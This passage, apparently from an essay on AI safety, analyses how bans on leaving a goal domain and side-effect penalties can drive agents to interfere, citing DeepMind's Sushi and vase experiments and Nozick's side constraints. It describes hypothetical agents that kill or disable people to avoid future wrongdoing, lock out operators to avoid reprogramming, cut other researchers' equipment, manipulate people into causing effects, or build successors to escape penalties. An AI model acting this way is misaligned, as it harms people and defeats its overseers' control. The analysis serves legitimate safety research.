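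An AI with this view might just refuse to help people have children. But D'Alessandro considers an AI that interprets its duty as making sure it never does wrong in the future. Suppose it expects people to use it, or a later version of it, to settle other galaxies and create at least 10²³ new people. To minimize its own wrongdoing over time, it may decide to disable or kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today before they can use it. An AI that also refused to do anything wrong in the process might try to persuade people to stop having children, and a very persuasive AI could succeed.

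These scenarios require an AI that is powerful enough to carry out its plan and that takes its principles to their logical conclusion. D’Alessandro thinks people with the same principles are less dangerous because common sense, uncertainty and social pressure restrain them. He doesn't argue that every set of moral rules is unsafe. Barrington could reply that a separate absolute ban on killing would exclude the worst plans. D’Alessandro answers that this ban needs a workable way to handle risk and may conflict with the AI's other duties.

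Another of D'Alessandro's examples concerns the view that more deaths are not worse than fewer. Some philosophers who hold this view recommend a weighted coin toss when someone can save only one of two groups. In a choice between losing everyone and losing half of humanity, the toss would give extinction a one-in-three chance. A ban that treats all exits as equally bad has a similar defect.

A ban on exits can have the same ambiguity about future acts. "Do not cause an exit" can mean that the agent must refuse each dangerous act when it arises, or that it must make sure it never performs one. Suppose the operators plan to reprogram the diamond maximizer tomorrow to collide graphite blocks. On the first reading, the agent can let them, because it causes no exit today. On the second, it has a reason to dismantle the launcher tonight or lock the operators out. If it also has Barrington's duty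 not to interfere with their control, its duties conflict, and the designers have to decide in advance which takes priority.

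## The sushi conveyor belt: when a ban makes an agent interfere with others

Others besides the diamond maximizer and its operators could take the world out of D. Physicists run new experiments, engineers invent new materials, and societies change what their words apply to. The ban may give an agent a reason to stop all of them, and experiments with similar rules show how this can happen.

### A dish on a belt

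In 2018 a team at DeepMind, an AI laboratory, was looking for a general way to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an agent at each step

r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is its ordinary reward, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty.

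In the Sushi environment, the agent moves around a small grid that represents a restaurant. After each of its actions, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square closer to a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt doesn't get it there any faster than leaving the dish alone.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the dish. Two of the measures the team tried for d, relative reachability and attainable utility, depend on what the agent could still bring about. Relative reachability averages, over all states, how much harder each is to reach now than from the baseline. Once the person has eaten the dish, the agent can't reach any state where it is uneaten, so the penalty rises. The agent avoids this increase by taking the dish away before the person eats it. On a scale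 where 1 is the best behavior and 0 is taking the dish, both measures scored 0 with this baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

A third measure, which penalized the agent according to how hard it was to return to the baseline, did not lead to interference. The baseline was the starting state, which was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. Similarly, when every plan is certain to leave the states where the goal is defined, a ban gives the agent no reason to prefer one plan over another.

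The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the dish in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for it. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. With either baseline, all three measures scored close to 1.

In a second environment, the belt carries a vase that breaks at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, some versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevented it by penalizing each action only once.

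In a third environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner where the box gets stuck. Penalizing the agent only for how hard it is to get back to the baseline state failed with all three baselines, because both pushes are irreversible and received the maximum penalty.

### Later results

Interference also appeared in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a richer simulation in which agents move among patterns of colored cells. Some patterns are static, while others keep generating new patterns at random. Training with a side-effect penalty made agents less safe around the random patterns, because they destroyed new patterns to bring the world closer to its initial state.

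The DeepMind team then defined interference formally in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). They set the task reward to zero, leaving only the reward or penalty for side effects. If some policy scores higher than doing nothing under this reward, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" tests agents that earn a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In the Sushi environment, one such agent took the dish off the belt in every episode, because some future task might involve it. A second version got full credit for a task if it could do as well as an agent that had done nothing so far, and it never took the dish. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the first version interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode and the second 0.05 times. The paper proves that the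 second version creates no incentive to interfere if each action has only one possible result, but leaves open what happens when chance is involved.

Researchers have not settled on one baseline. The 2020 work returned to comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start, while *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility and adjusts the weight of the penalty as the agent acts. This gives a guarantee about how often violations occur, though someone still has to define what counts as a violation.

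### Preventing exits and not causing them

The ban can be worded in two ways, which correspond to these baselines. "The world must never leave D" covers any exit, no matter who causes it, like a penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline. "I must never cause an exit" covers only the agent's own actions.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same distinction about rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint forbids people to violate rights, whatever their goal. A theory that instead made minimizing violations a goal would permit one violation to prevent several others. *Nozick on Rights* gives the example of a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten. If his goal is to minimize killings of innocent people, he should carry out the execution. A side constraint against such killings forbids it, and he faces no conflict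 of duties because the constraint doesn't require him to prevent killings by others.

A side constraint also forbids an agent from committing a violation now even if doing so would prevent the agent from committing more later, so it gives the diamond maximizer no reason to lock out operators who plan to reprogram it.

Nozick argued that it can be rational to care about rights without trying to minimize violations of them, because each person is an end and nobody may use them as a tool for other people's purposes, as Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) explains. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) objects that he never gave a sustained justification for this. His answer doesn't carry over to exits, since an exit may not wrong anyone. But designers don't need a moral justification for a side constraint on exits. They can adopt one simply because they don't want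 an agent that takes people's food away.

### A laser in the workshop

In this example, a group of physicists shares the workshop with the diamond maximizer. Tonight they plan to fire a laser at a speck of carbon to strip the electrons from its nuclei. Their laser is unreliable, so they have a 0.6 chance of causing an exit. The agent can wait, press graphite or collide it, with the same yields and risks as before, and it can also cut the laser's power. The table leaves out the tiny risk of waiting.

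| Plan | Diamond | Chance of any exit | Increase over waiting | Chance that the agent's own work causes an exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Press | 10 | 0.6004 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| Collide | 100 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Cut power, wait | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut power, press | 10 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Cut power, collide | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose the highest permitted chance is 0.01. Under the first wording, this limit applies to the chance of any exit, so the agent can't even wait while the laser has power. It cuts the power and presses graphite. If the physicists bring a battery the next day, the agent has the same reason to disconnect it or lock them out.

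An agent that minimizes the number of exits could even cause one itself. If the physicists had planned a hundred shots, the agent could prevent them by firing the laser once at a power that burned it out, much as the sheriff could execute one person to save ten.

A natural formula for the second wording is the increase in the chance of an exit compared with waiting, counting any decrease as zero. This passes the formal test for interference because, with no task reward, no plan scores better than waiting. But the agent does have a task. Colliding graphite raises the chance of an exit from 0.6 to 0.64, and that increase is over the limit. If the agent also cuts the laser's power, the chance falls to 0.1, which counts as no increase. The agent therefore stops the physicists' experiment so that it can run its own.

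In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues discuss a related problem. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and should not break the vase itself the other nine times. They therefore suggest comparing the outcome in each case with what would have happened in that same case, instead of comparing averages, but they see no clear way to do this outside a simulation.

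Under this comparison, the agent in the workshop no longer benefits from cutting the power. Colliding graphite adds an exit in 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, of cases, whether or not the laser has power. But if the laser worked 95% of the time, colliding graphite would add an exit in only 0.5% of cases, and the agent could go ahead because the physicists would probably have taken the world out of D anyway.

The rule in the last column avoids this by judging each exit separately. In *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner proposed that an agent escapes the penalty for an effect only if the same effect would have happened anyway, at the same time, in the same way and to the same objects. A laser shot at a speck of carbon therefore doesn't exempt the agent from the penalty for a collision between two blocks of graphite. The agent presses, and the rule gives it no reason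 to touch the laser.

The agent's goal might still give it a reason to interfere. If the agent multiplies each yield by the chance of staying in D, pressing scores about 4 while the laser has power and 9.99 once the power is off, so the agent cuts the power to protect its diamond. If it instead calculates the yield given that no exit happens, pressing scores 10 whether the power is on or off. So even with the second wording, the designers have to choose how the agent scores exits that other people cause.

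### What would have happened without the agent

To know whether it caused an exit, the agent has to use its old ontology to predict what would have happened without it, but that ontology has no terms for the gas that the laser would create. The agent therefore needs a regime detector that works on hypothetical states as well as real ones.

It is also hard to define doing nothing. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent driving along a winding road, where the car would crash if the agent did nothing. If its actions were compared with that crash, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. The designers could instead compare its actions with a world where nobody had ever switched the agent on. But as the discussion under *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* points out, people would then probably have tried another design. That agent might have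 caused exits of its own.

The starting point of the comparison also matters. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door, because once the door is open, the vase breaks by default. The launcher in the workshop raises the same problem if, once charged, it always fires eventually. The agent could safely discharge it after charging it, but a stepwise rule gives the agent no reason to. A rule that compares the world with one where the agent never charged the launcher still counts the exit against the agent.

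The second wording allows the agent to stand by even with a perfect prediction. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Krakovna explains that a baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. If someone dies while the agent does nothing, the death is not part of the agent's impact. Likewise, if the physicists don't know that their laser is about to vaporize the whole workshop, the ban gives the agent no reason to warn them.

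### Getting others to cross

If the agent is not responsible for exits that other people cause, it could get around the ban by getting them to cause one. Turner considered an agent that pushes a vase within reach of a person, who then decides to break it. If the rule counts this against the agent, the agent has a reason to restrict what people can do. If the rule doesn't count people's reactions, the agent can manipulate or threaten them into causing the effects it wants. Turner suspected that no rule could avoid this trade-off without value judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Cohen and Hutter's theorem also does not rule out crossings by other people, since it lets the mentor cause new events.

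The diamond maximizer may even gain from an exit. Suppose it calculates its yield on the condition that no exit happens, and its press makes 10 units on half of all days and jams on the other half, for an average of 5. If it persuades the physicists to fire their laser whenever the press jams, and only then, those days drop out of the calculation and the average rises to 10, even though the agent has caused no exit with its own equipment.

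If the designers held the agent responsible whenever it made someone else's exit more likely, it would have to avoid sweeping the floor, heating the room and keeping the lights on, since these all make the physicists' experiment more likely to work. The agent would then be useless to anyone who shared the building. People usually distinguish ordinary services from incitement by purpose and custom, which a definition of D doesn't include.

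An agent can also act through something it builds. Armstrong showed in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that an agent with the stepwise baseline can build a successor and then do nothing forever. Each step then matches its own baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the successor does. A reader replied that the agent should predict the successor's effects when building it and be penalized for them then, but the discussion didn't settle whether this would discourage the agent from building one.

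Comparing the world with one where the agent never acted seems safer here. The successor's exits would not have happened in that world, so the agent has a reason to restrain its successor. This is also interference, but most people would welcome it.

### After others have crossed

Under the second wording, the physicists may succeed in firing their laser. The agent has broken no rule, but the workshop is now outside D and none of the agent's plans has a defined utility. If the atoms re-form within seconds, the agent can pause and then resume work. If the physicists keep the carbon hot for a year, the agent has no goal during that time, unless the designers have decided what it should do outside D.

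The agent might try to bring the world back into D, since a ban on leaving doesn't forbid returning. It would then switch off the physicists' experiment after the world had left D, so the second wording would only have delayed the interference.

Sometimes people would want the agent to reverse a change. A reader of *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* imagined a wizard who brainwashes a person into being a willing slave, and thought most people would undo this, by force if necessary. The reply was that this differs from creating a new being who wants to serve, because the victim had earlier preferences about their own future, and reversing the change would partly satisfy them. By that reasoning, the agent should leave the laser alone, since the physicists wanted the experiment. But to apply this reasoning, the agent has to know who a change affects and what they wanted beforehand.

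### Whether the rule locks in the status quo

Another reader worried that Armstrong's rule might favor the present only because it is the present, and tested this by reversing his example. In one version, everyone in another world is happier than people are here, because their desires fit together perfectly, but none of them can conceive of liberty. The reader asked whether anyone should change them to value liberty, and whether people here should become like them. The reader found these questions ambiguous, which seemed to support some bias towards the status quo. But the reversal also suggested that neither world deserves special treatment for being the one that exists. The reader then asked whether the rule, taken to an extreme, would lock in the status quo and allow only Pareto improvements, which benefit some people and harm nobody.

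Armstrong answered that the rule locks in only present moral preferences. He was trying to work out the values of a specific person at a specific time, and judged by those values, having different ones would be a loss. Those values can still be traded off against each other, so a change that harms some people can be an improvement overall.

This answer works for a penalty that other preferences can outweigh, but not for a hard prohibition. D is also a set of states of the world, so the first wording does lock in physical and social conditions. The conditions it protects depend on when the designers define D. An agent built in 1960 would have tried to prevent the first heart transplants, while one built today would treat them as ordinary surgery.

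Under the second wording, the agent would let surgeons perform the first transplant but would refuse to assist them. One such agent would make little difference, but if agents like it did most of the world's surgery and research, people would have few ways to try anything outside D. The status quo could then last even though no agent had interfered with anyone.
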